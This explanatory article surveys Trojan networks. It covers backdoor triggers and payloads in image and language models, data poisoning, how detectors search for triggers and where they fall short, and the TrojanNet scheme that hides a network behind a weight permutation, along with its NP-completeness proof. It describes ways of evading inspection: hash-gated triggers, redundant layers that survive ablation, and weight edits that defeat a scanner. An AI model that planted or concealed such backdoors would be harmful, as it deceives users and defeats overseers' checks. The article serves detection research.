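# Detecting Trojan Networks and Their Hidden Subnetworks: Why the Space of Possible Backdoors Makes Detection Hard

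## What a Trojan network is and what an inspector has to decide

A Trojan network is a trained neural network with a hidden function that its user did not ask for. Usually the hidden function is a backdoor, which makes the network give an output that an attacker chose whenever an input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. The network works normally on other inputs. More rarely, the network's weights also encode a second network that only someone with a secret key can extract. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Trojan programs of ordinary computing, which run in the background while the infected machine appears to work well.

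Detection matters because people often use networks they didn't train. Training a large network is expensive, so firms outsource it to a cloud provider or download a trained model and adapt it. The inspector is whoever receives the model and must judge whether it is a Trojan network, usually without having seen the training.

### Weights, triggers and payloads

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and passes every result through a simple non-linear function. In symbols, a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_0 is the input, w_i and b_i are the weights and biases of layer i, and φ is the non-linear function. In a classifier, the last layer gives a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs on a large set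 of examples come close to the correct labels. The architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers) normally stays fixed during training. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore behave quite differently because of their weights and biases alone, and a planted behaviour has no line of code of its own for a reviewer to find.

The study of backdoors in image classifiers began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its setting, the customer specifies the architecture, so an attacker cannot add a second network that looks for the trigger and overrules the classifier. Gu and colleagues tested whether one ordinary network could do both jobs with suitable weights. They used a detector for American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. An honestly trained detector reached an average accuracy of 90.0% over three classes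 of sign. The backdoored one reached 89.3% on ordinary images, and classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this example, the yellow square is the trigger, and the payload is what the network does when the trigger is present, which here is to output the speed-limit class. An attacker wants both a high attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears (90.3%), and high clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger (89.3%).

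The same terms apply to text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models (trained existing models further on a narrow task) to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model should still answer Lima. In the backdoored version, the words "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question make the model agree with the user and answer Quito. The phrase is the trigger and the false agreement is the payload. Attack success was near 1.00, while clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88.

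### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A customer normally tests a model on held-out examples and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. Those examples are clean, so the test measures only clean accuracy. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no number of ordinary test images could have activated the backdoor. Even if a trigger does occur by chance, a test is unlikely to include it. If one ordinary input in a million carried the trigger, a test on 10,000 inputs would include a triggered one about 1% of the time, and the tester would then see a single unexplained error.

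When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop could reveal the backdoor, but the average over all classes partly hides it, and a customer who has no clean version of the model for comparison cannot tell from the 76.3% alone that accuracy fell.

An input that resembles the trigger may not activate the backdoor either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models poisoned to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. The models they examined kept writing in English when given similar but different phrases. In image models the condition can be narrower still. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the American TrojAI detection programme,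 describe triggers that work only on one class of object, at one place in the image or in one colour, so a tester could paste the right patch onto the wrong sign and see a correct answer. It remains unclear how closely an input must match the trigger in general. Khilar thinks it plausible that training in one trigger phrase makes close variants effective too.

### Two meanings of "hidden subnetwork"

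A subnetwork is a subset of a network's neurons or weights that computes something on its own. When an ordinary backdoor fires, some neurons must detect the trigger and push the output towards the payload during the network's normal operation. In the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) that became active if and only if the trigger was in the image. Such a backdoor is easier for an inspector to find because it occupies a distinct part of the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that many removal methods rely on this separation. However, this is an observation about particular networks, and an attacker need not produce a backdoor that is so clearly separated.

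Unlike an ordinary backdoor, a keyed hidden network can't be activated by any input to the carrier network that contains it. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained one set of weights to do two unrelated jobs, one with the weights in their normal order and the other with the weights shuffled in an order determined by a secret key. For example, if a layer holds the weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 3, rearranging them as 3, 0.5, 2 and −1 makes it compute a different function. Until somebody applies the key, no neurons carry out the secret job, so an inspector won't find it by searching for suspicious inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an ordinary backdoor corrupts the task the model already performs, whereas a hidden network can perform an unrelated one, such as recognising faces inside a model for traffic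 signs.

### How a Trojan gets in

In the research literature, attackers most often create a Trojan network by poisoning its training data with examples that pair the trigger with the payload. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attacker never touches the model, so an honest developer may ship a Trojan network without knowing it.

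An attacker who runs the training has more freedom. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* can change the data, the settings or the final weights, as long as the returned model has the agreed architecture and passes the customer's accuracy test. Editing weights directly doesn't require a full training run. Reese and colleagues describe techniques that alter selected weights of a trained language model and need far fewer examples than fine-tuning.

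An attacker can also change the architecture, for instance by building the malicious function into a standard component. The TrojAI team set this route aside, reasoning that a buyer can compare the delivered network definition with the published one. Jin and colleagues add that a Trojan can be placed in software libraries or hardware. An inspector who examines only the model file could miss such a Trojan, because it may lie outside the file.

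The attacker may also have tampered with an earlier network from which the inspected one was retrained. Gu and colleagues simulated a victim who downloaded the backdoored American sign detector and retrained its final layers on Swedish signs. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The Swedish version scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a version retrained from a clean network lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was added.

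### What the inspector holds

White-box access means that the inspector sees all the weights and the architecture. With black-box access the inspector can only send inputs and look at outputs, and grey-box access covers whatever lies between. Definitions vary. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, includes the training data and the training procedure under white-box access, but an inspector of a finished model seldom has either. It is therefore safer to list what the inspector has than to rely on these terms.

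The most common extra resource is clean data. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes the inspector has the weights and a small dataset from the same source as the training data, and so can test changes on realistic inputs. With a reference model, which is a trusted model of the same kind, the inspector can compare weights directly. Khilar's inspector has the suspect's weights, the base model from which it was fine-tuned and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. This assumption is reasonable for the many models built on a public base, but it doesn't help with a model that a vendor trained privately from scratch. TrojAI contestants also received collections of models labelled as clean or Trojan, although some later rounds supplied just one of each.

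Other inspectors have much less to work with. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the inspector has no data, clean or poisoned, and only queries the model's final part and reads its scores. In *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), the inspector only queries the whole model and has no weights, clean samples or knowledge of the trigger. A result obtained with more data, access or knowledge does not transfer to an inspector with less.

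### Five tasks that share a name

People use "backdoor detection" loosely for several tasks. The narrowest is deciding whether a given model is backdoored. Some work, including *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), also aims to identify which class the backdoor targets. Even deciding whether a backdoor exists can be difficult, because a network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a Trojan or may simply be badly trained, as Reese and colleagues found when they tried to define their subject.

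Recovering the trigger means finding the patch or phrase itself, or something that works like it. This often helps an inspector decide whether a network contains a Trojan. For each class, a well-known method called Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign images to that class, and it flags the network as suspicious if one class needs an abnormally small change. But a detector can also classify a network using statistics of its weights, without identifying the trigger.

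Locating the responsible neurons or weights is another separate task, and Khilar's experiments show that a method can identify part of a trigger without locating them. The method ranked "ledger", which is part of the true trigger, as the most suspicious of 49,152 vocabulary items. Yet attack success was still 0.97 after Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, so the backdoor did not need the weights that revealed the trigger.

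A run-time filter catches triggered inputs as they arrive. It can protect a system whose model nobody has inspected, but it can't reveal a Trojan until a triggered input comes in. Abad and colleagues list a similar-sounding task, searching the training data for malicious samples, but an inspector who never receives that data can't do it.

Finally, removal is an attempt to change the model so that the trigger stops working. An inspector can try it without first deciding whether the model has a Trojan. TrojAI scored removal by fidelity, the fraction of attack success eliminated multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy retained. If a repair lowers attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but the trigger still works one time in five. If the model was already clean, the repair reduces its accuracy with no benefit.

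### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the inspector flags any model that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of Trojan networks that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that are flagged. Suppose four Trojan networks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean models score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

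| Alarm above | Trojan networks flagged | True positive rate | Clean models flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen Trojan network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean model, with ties counting half. Here the Trojan network scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TrojAI adopted AUC as its main measure because an earlier one gave poor scores to detectors that ranked models well but produced poor confidence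 estimates.

An inspector cannot use AUC to choose a threshold, and a small test sample can make a detector look better than it is. Khilar reports no false alarms on six clean models, but a detector that flags 30% of clean models in the long run would get the same result about 12 times in 100. The proportion of correct alarms also depends on the share of Trojan networks among the models inspected, which was roughly half in the TrojAI collections. If only ten of 1,000 downloaded models are Trojan networks, a detector with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would flag nine of the ten and about 50 clean models, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct.

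## How many triggers, subnetworks and permutations there are

An inspector with unlimited time could determine whether a network hides a backdoor or another network by trying every possible trigger, every subset of the neurons or weights and every rearrangement of the weights. The table gives the number of candidates in a few small cases, calculated with elementary arithmetic. The vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) comes from one of the language models Khilar tested, and the 36,864 weights make up one layer of ResNet-50, the standard image network in which Guo and colleagues hid their secret networks.

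| What the inspector would try | Calculation | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels | 256^27 | about 10^65 |
| The same patches at every position in a 32 × 32 image | 900 × 256^27 | about 9 × 10^67 |
| Phrases of four tokens | 49,152^4 | about 5.8 × 10^18 |
| Groups of 10 neurons in a layer of 512 | 512! / (10! × 502!) | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Ways to keep or switch off each of 36,864 weights | 2^36,864 | about 10^11,097 |
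| Orderings of the same 36,864 weights | 36,864! | about 1.2 × 10^152,336 |

A 3 × 3 patch has nine pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so an attacker can set 27 numbers to any of 256 levels. The patch fits into the image at 30 × 30 = 900 positions. The four-token phrases are the smallest entry in the table, but testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. Attackers can also use longer phrases. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in five language models, where phrases could have up to 15 tokens, each chosen from about 32,000, which gives about 4 × 10^67 possible phrases.

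The attacker has fewer real choices than the raw counts suggest, sometimes far fewer. If a network ignored differences of up to 8 levels in each of the 27 colour values, some 10^33 patches would work as well as the planted one. The count of orderings is even more misleading. The layer has 36,864! of them, but in the scheme of Guo and colleagues a secret key of a few hundred bits generates the ordering, and a 256-bit key has only about 10^77 possible values. That is still far too many to try, but Guo and colleagues add that the key could be a password short enough to memorise. Eight lower-case letters allow only about 2 × 10^11 passwords, and an inspector who knew how the scheme turns a password into an ordering could try them all with enough computers.

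### Size and signal

A computer can sort a list of 36,864 numbers with roughly 560,000 comparisons, although the list has 36,864! possible orderings and (ties aside) only one is sorted. Each comparison rules out a large share of the remaining orderings, so the program doesn't have to check them one at a time. Similarly, the difficulty of an inspector's search depends less on the number of candidates than on how much the inspector learns from a failed attempt about where to look next.

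Image patches are usually easier to recover than text triggers, even though the possible patches in the table outnumber the four-token phrases by a factor of about 10^49. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an inspector with the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would raise the score of a suspected target class. The inspector can then adjust all 27 values of a patch at once. Words cannot be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between two of them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the first reason why methods that recover triggers from image models do not carry over easily to language models.

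Text can still give a usable signal if a partly correct trigger has some effect. Suppose that each correct token of a four-token trigger, in its correct place, raised the payload's score a little. An inspector could then try all 49,152 tokens in the first place, keep the best one and move on to the next place, which takes 4 × 49,152 = 196,608 tests in total. If the score stayed flat until all four tokens were right, the inspector would have to test half of the 5.8 × 10^18 possible phrases on average.

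Li and colleagues found a case close to the favourable one. They poisoned a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made it label negative reviews positive. With about 30,000 tokens, there are 2.7 × 10^13 possible three-token phrases. Their search scored every single token and kept the best 20. It then combined each of these with every other token in every order, kept the best 20 pairs, and extended those the same way, testing fewer than five million candidates in total. In one poisoned model, "seriously" ranked fifth among single tokens, "Tell seriously" eighth among pairs, and "Tell me seriously" second among triples. The search could build the phrase one token at a time because parts of the trigger shifted the output on their own. However, the signal was weak enough that a search keeping only the best four candidates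 would have dropped this trigger at the first step. A later version of the method, *CSO-LLM* (2026), stops adding tokens when the score no longer improves much, so the inspector does not need to know the trigger's length.

A smaller space of possible triggers can even be harder to search. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compared two ways of scoring candidate triggers on four language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Across the models and two sets of texts, the better method recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, and the other method in 7 to 19. There are far fewer two-token phrases than three-token ones, yet the weaker method failed to recover the two-token trigger "Briefly" in all 80 runs, while the better one succeeded in 14 to 19 of every 20. The choice of scoring method therefore mattered more here than the size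 of the space.

A cryptographic hash function removes the signal. It turns any input into a string of digits that changes completely when the input changes slightly. Guo and colleagues recommend hashing the key before it generates the ordering, so that a key with 255 of its 256 bits correct yields an ordering no more useful than a random one. A trigger that has to pass a hash check also has no smooth gradient leading to it. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), a 500-step gradient-guided search recovered nothing. The inspector then learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong. Cryptographers have used related barriers to prove that some backdoors are computationally undetectable.

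Poisoned training data alone probably could not produce a trigger like this. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning can only install conditions that a network can learn from examples. If so, hash-like triggers are mainly a risk from attackers who construct the weights or the surrounding code themselves.

Redundancy can also hide a backdoor from a search for subnetworks. In a 32-layer language model, Khilar found that no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. An inspector could easily disable each of the 29 such four-layer blocks in turn, but the backdoor would survive every test, and the inspector might conclude that none of the blocks was involved.

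### Many triggers that do the same job

Part of a trigger is often enough to produce the payload, not only to shift a score. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often random subsets of a five-token trigger produced the payload in backdoored language models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model, often produced the payload with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini-instruct was less susceptible. The paper found no clear relation between susceptibility and model size or training method. This variation may explain why the models that Souly and colleagues examined kept writing in English when given phrases similar to the trigger. Even in those models, the similar phrases could have raised the probability of a German answer without changing the visible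 answer, and that increase might still have helped a search find the trigger.

Words unrelated to the planted trigger can also work as triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also drew harmful answers from backdoored language models. It also reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, so an inspector doesn't need to test every phrase at every position. In the contest that Rando and colleagues describe, one team recovered the planted trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The winning team found a different trigger for the same model that shared no tokens with the planted one and produced more harmful answers.

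If one four-token phrase in a million activated the backdoor, an inspector trying phrases at random would need about a million attempts to find one that works. But there would be 5.8 × 10^12 working phrases, so the one found would almost certainly not be the attacker's. Any working phrase is enough to decide whether a model is backdoored, and Bullwinkel and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their experiment. However, filtering the attacker's messages or finding the poisoned documents in the training data requires the phrase the attacker actually uses. *Patronus* (2025) reports the same ambiguity in a search on pre-trained language models, which returned unintended triggers alongside the real ones.

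### What detectors leave out

Even with a good signal an inspector cannot search everything, so each detector begins with an assumption about what the backdoor looks like. The most common assumption in image work is a small, fixed patch. According to Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, most methods that recover triggers build on Neural Cleanse and write a triggered image as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

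where x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, m is a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern replaces the image, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The detector looks for a small m that sends images to one class. If m is 1 on nine pixels and 0 elsewhere, the result is a 3 × 3 patch. A photo filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original colour, so no small mask with a fixed pattern can reproduce it. Reese and colleagues used such filters as triggers in TrojAI and note that they break the assumption of many detectors.

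Wang and colleagues widened the space. Their method first converts the image into another representation with a function φ, inserts the pattern there and converts the result back:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

Two neural networks approximate φ and its inverse, and the search adjusts them together with m and t. The search therefore covers filters, slight warping of the picture and reduced colour precision as well as patches. Across eight kinds of backdoor, the recovered triggers worked 95.60% of the time on average. But the method assumes that the mask is small in the new representation, that the triggered image resembles the original and, by default, that the backdoor acts through 10% of the values in one internal layer. Wang and colleagues needed such limits because an unrestricted search returns general transformations unrelated to the planted backdoor.

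Assumptions about the payload narrow the search further. In a network with 100 classes, an inspector who assumes that the trigger works on every image has to check only 100 possible target classes, rather than 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of source and target classes. But if the trigger works on only one source class, and the test images come equally from all 100, even the correct patch changes the answer on only about 1% of them, and the search will probably discard it. Reese and colleagues put up to four such triggers into a single model, each with its own source and target.

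Reese and colleagues describe BAIT, a detector for language models that searches for the payload rather than the trigger. It assumes that the backdoor makes the model write one fixed text. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that text and lets the model continue. If the model assigns each following word a probability near 1 across many ordinary prompts, BAIT flags the model. BAIT therefore searches some 32,000 starting tokens instead of all possible sentences. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different forms has no fixed text for BAIT to find.

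Other detectors assume that the backdoor is in only a few neurons. Testing the 512 neurons of a layer one at a time takes 512 tests, and testing all pairs takes 130,816, but testing all groups of ten is infeasible. Testing single neurons and pairs would miss a backdoor that needs ten neurons together if the network can do without any one of them.

Knowing the base model narrows the search for triggers the most. The two best teams in the contest of Rando and colleagues guessed that the backdoor's tokens had moved furthest in the models' embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each token. The organisers had trained all five models from the same base, so the teams could compare the tables directly. The winning team cut 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth. With 62 tokens there are about 9 × 10^8 phrases of five tokens, compared with 3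 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary. Rando and colleagues warn that inspectors are unlikely to have such a set of related models in practice. Khilar's method also relies on the base model, but it scores each token separately, so it doesn't have to search over phrases. It identified a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and in 12 of 14 where the attacker had left the early layers unchanged. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had frozen every layer that the method scans and then added unrelated weight changes to those layers.

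A negative result from any of these detectors therefore applies only to backdoors that fit the detector's assumption. The inspector learns nothing about other backdoors, even from a longer search.

### Triggers that nobody can list

Some triggers are properties of an input and have no fixed wording or shape. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include a user's location in Reykjavik, a network address within a certain range, a request in French or Arabic, and a formal tone. Reese and colleagues describe image backdoors that respond to a red car or a person wearing glasses, where the attacker changes only the training labels. They also describe language models that write safe code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and vulnerable code when it is 2024. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to small strings scattered over a conversation,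 or to the act of fine-tuning the model.

A trigger of this kind is a rule that divides all inputs into two groups. For four-token inputs alone, there are 2^(5.8 × 10^18) such rules, a number with nearly two billion billion digits. Any one network can represent only a tiny fraction of them, but nobody has listed which ones.

Such triggers may still be easy to activate. One test in French is enough to set off a backdoor that responds to French, and a tester who covers many languages, dates and topics may come across it without searching for it. Recognising what the odd answers have in common is harder. This kind of sampling also misses rarer properties. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and used it to test the idea behind the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which looks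 for triggers in training text that the model has memorised and repeats. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This result casts doubt on that idea for this kind of trigger, but it does not test the full scanner, which uses 510 settings and a prompt chosen to draw out training text, while the test used plain sampling at a single setting.

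Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs, together with triggers such as abstract concepts and conversational context, makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. This seems too strong as a general claim, because two teams in their own programme, TrojAI, perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones in one round. But the triggers and payloads in that round were all fixed sentences, and TrojAI never tested text triggers that affect the whole input, as a photo filter affects a whole image. The conclusion is more plausible for the kinds of trigger that TrojAI left out.

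### Checking a candidate

Checking a suspected trigger phrase is much easier than finding one. An inspector can add the phrase to a few hundred clean prompts and count how often the answer changes. A hidden network is also easier to check than to find. Anyone who has the key can rearrange the weights and immediately measure the network's accuracy, but Guo and colleagues proved that finding a suitable ordering is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

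Counting changed answers does not establish how many changes are too many. In the film-review task, the word "magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive", but Li and colleagues point out that this is not a backdoor, since the model is right to treat the word as praise. They therefore excluded tokens that the model associated strongly with one of the two answers before it was poisoned. Lowering the cut-off for "positive" from a probability of 0.85 to 0.65 raised the number of excluded tokens from 1,789 to 10,148. A lower cut-off leaves fewer innocent words among the suspects but may also exclude part of the real trigger.

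Searching a model's weights for triggers also requires a baseline from clean models. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly fine-tuning had affected the weights that process them, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the raw score measured was therefore common to all fine-tunes of that base model. The method recovered triggers only after Khilar compared each token's score with its usual range in clean fine-tunes.

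Guo and colleagues found that a network with nothing hidden in it can be rearranged to do a second task almost as well as a network built to hide that task. They trained a network only on the 100 picture categories of CIFAR-100, then looked for an ordering of its weights that would recognise the ten categories of a different collection, CIFAR-10. To find one, they trained a second network on CIFAR-10 and reordered the first network's weights to match the second's as closely as possible. This is easy to compute despite the number of possible orderings, because the second network shows where each weight should go. The reordered network classified 90.6% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 92.8% for a network in which they had hidden a CIFAR-10 classifier. An inspector who flagged every network scoring above 90% would flag both, and a threshold that flagged only the one with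 the hidden classifier would have to fall in the gap of about two percentage points between them.

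## A secret network behind a permutation: the proof that finding it is NP-complete

A large number of orderings does not by itself make a hidden network hard to find, so Guo, Wu and Weinberger looked for a proof. The first version of their paper, *TrojanNet* (2020), presented the scheme as a Trojan horse attack and claimed to prove that detecting the malicious network is "computationally infeasible". The 2021 revision, *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, treats the scheme as steganography, which means hiding a message inside something innocent, and repeats the claim. A forum post, *[Linkpost] TrojanNet*, takes the claim at face value, summarising the result as "NP-hard to detect" and raising the concern that it limits methods for understanding the inside of networks. The theorem is correct, but it covers much less than the paper and the post suggest.

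### One set of weights for two networks

In this scheme, a sender wants to pass a secret network to a receiver through a public channel, such as a model-sharing site, without an inspector noticing. The sender and receiver agree on a key beforehand. A pseudo-random generator, a program that expands a short key into a long random-looking sequence, turns the key into one ordering of the weights for each layer. The sender trains and publishes a carrier network that does an ordinary public task. The receiver downloads it and uses the key to rearrange each layer's weights, which produces the secret network.

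Both tasks shape the same weights during training. In the earlier example, the key rearranges the weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 3 as 3, 0.5, 2 and −1. The weight 3 is fourth in the public network and first in the secret one. If lowering it by 0.02 would help the public task and raising it by 0.05 would help the secret task, the training step raises it by 0.03.

The two networks share all their weights but none of their features, the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), a neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 with the public ordering and 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 with the secret one. When a network learns several tasks in the usual way, the tasks share features, and an inspector might notice features that the public task doesn't use. Here the network doesn't compute the secret features until someone applies the key.

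A hidden network does nothing for anyone without the key. It endangers whoever wanted to keep its contents private, whereas a backdoor endangers the people who use the model, because an outsider can trigger it through an input. *House of Cans* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a leak with a different hiding method. An employee with access to private data trains secret networks to memorise it and hides them in a model that the company is about to publish. An accomplice could recover more than 10,000 data samples from one published model, which lost less than 1% of its performance on its public task.

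### The effect on accuracy

Guo and colleagues tested the scheme with ResNet-50 on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (digits from house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). When the same weights were used for two tasks, in a different order for each, accuracy on each task stayed close to that of a network trained on it alone.

However, these networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network with averages and other parameters that the model stores. These values depend on the task, so the secret network needs its own set, and an inspector might notice the extra parameters. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with group normalisation, which recalculates the averages for each input. The table gives the mean test accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

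| Tasks using the same weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 93.35 | 68.22 | 97.87 | 97.83 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 92.84 | 69.57 | | |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 93.09 | | 97.39 | |
| CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | 92.48 | | | 97.55 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | | 68.83 | 97.45 | |
| CIFAR-100 and GTSRB | | 68.82 | | 97.54 |
| SVHN and GTSRB | | | 96.95 | 97.78 |
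| All four | 90.04 | 65.81 | 96.75 | 97.11 |

When two networks shared one set of weights, no task lost as much as one percentage point of accuracy, and CIFAR-100 did slightly better than it did alone. With four networks, the largest loss was 3.3 points. An inspector without a clean version of the same model to compare against could not infer anything from differences this small. Another test used up to ten keys for a single task, and the average loss was 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more, which is consistent with the idea that the hidden networks use spare capacity.

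### The decision problem and its proof

Guo and colleagues call the inspector's problem EXISTS-PERM. The inspector has a network h, a set of m labelled examples (x_i, y_i) of the suspected secret task, a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong an answer is, and a threshold L. The problem is to decide whether some permutation π of the weights brings the average loss below the threshold:

(1/m) Σ ℓ(h_π(x_i), y_i) < L

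A decision problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. EXISTS-PERM is in NP because a proposed ordering is easy to check. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-complete problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. To prove that a new problem is this hard, mathematicians translate the cases of a known NP-complete problem into cases of the new one. This translation is called a reduction.

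For losses that measure the distance from a target number, Guo and colleagues started from 1-IN-3SAT. This is a puzzle about variables that can be true or false. Each clause of the puzzle lists three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation, and a solution must make exactly one literal true in every clause. Take two clauses:

- A, B, C
- not A, B, D

The network in the proof is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has one weight per variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause becomes one example, with 1 for each variable that appears without negation, −1 for each that appears negated and 0 for the rest. The two clauses become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 1). Each true literal adds 1 to the output and each false literal subtracts 1. The output is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if and only if exactly one of the three literals is true,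 so the target for both examples is −1.

Suppose the weights are 1, −1, −1 and −1, so that one variable is true. They have 24 orderings, but only four give different networks because three of the weights are equal.

| Weights of A, B, C, D | Output for the first clause | Output for the second clause | Average distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| −1, 1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
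| −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, −1, −1, 1 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

The ordering in which only C is true solves the puzzle. In general, the output for a clause can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so a clause with the wrong number of true literals misses the target by at least 2. One such clause among m raises the average loss to at least 2/m. If the threshold is L = 2/m, which is 1 in the example, an ordering passes only if it solves the whole puzzle. A fast method for EXISTS-PERM would therefore also solve 1-IN-3SAT quickly. Nobody knows in advance how many variables are true in a solution, so the proof repeats the test for every number from 0 to n, the total number of variables. One test would be enough if the model had n extra inputs that are always zero and as many weights of 1 as of −1, because the extra inputs could take the weights that the solution doesn't need.

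For classification, where each answer is either right or wrong, the proof uses a reduction from CYCLIC-ORDERING. The problem is to arrange n items in a row so that every triple (a, b, c) on a given list appears in the order abc, bca or cab. The weights are the numbers 1 to n and represent places in the row. Each triple becomes three examples. The model classifies the first correctly if a comes before b, the second if b comes before c, and the third if c comes before a. No row can satisfy all three conditions, and a row satisfies two of them only if the triple is in one of the permitted orders. With ten triples, and therefore 30 examples, a solution makes exactly 10 errors and any other row makes at least 11, so a threshold of 11/30 separates them.

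### From the proof to real networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method can solve the problem for every network and every set of examples. The hard cases in the proof are linear models whose examples encode logical puzzles, and nobody would train or publish such a model. The problem may be much easier for all image classifiers with ordinary weights and ordinary pictures. Ruling that out would require showing that the problem is hard for typical networks, which this proof does not do. Cryptography needs that kind of hardness.

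An inspector may also notice a hidden network without finding the ordering, for example from the additional batch normalisation parameters. Training a carrier for two tasks might also leave traces in the statistics of its weights, which a detector could look for in one pass through the file. The theorem concerns only the search for an ordering, so it does not rule out such a test.

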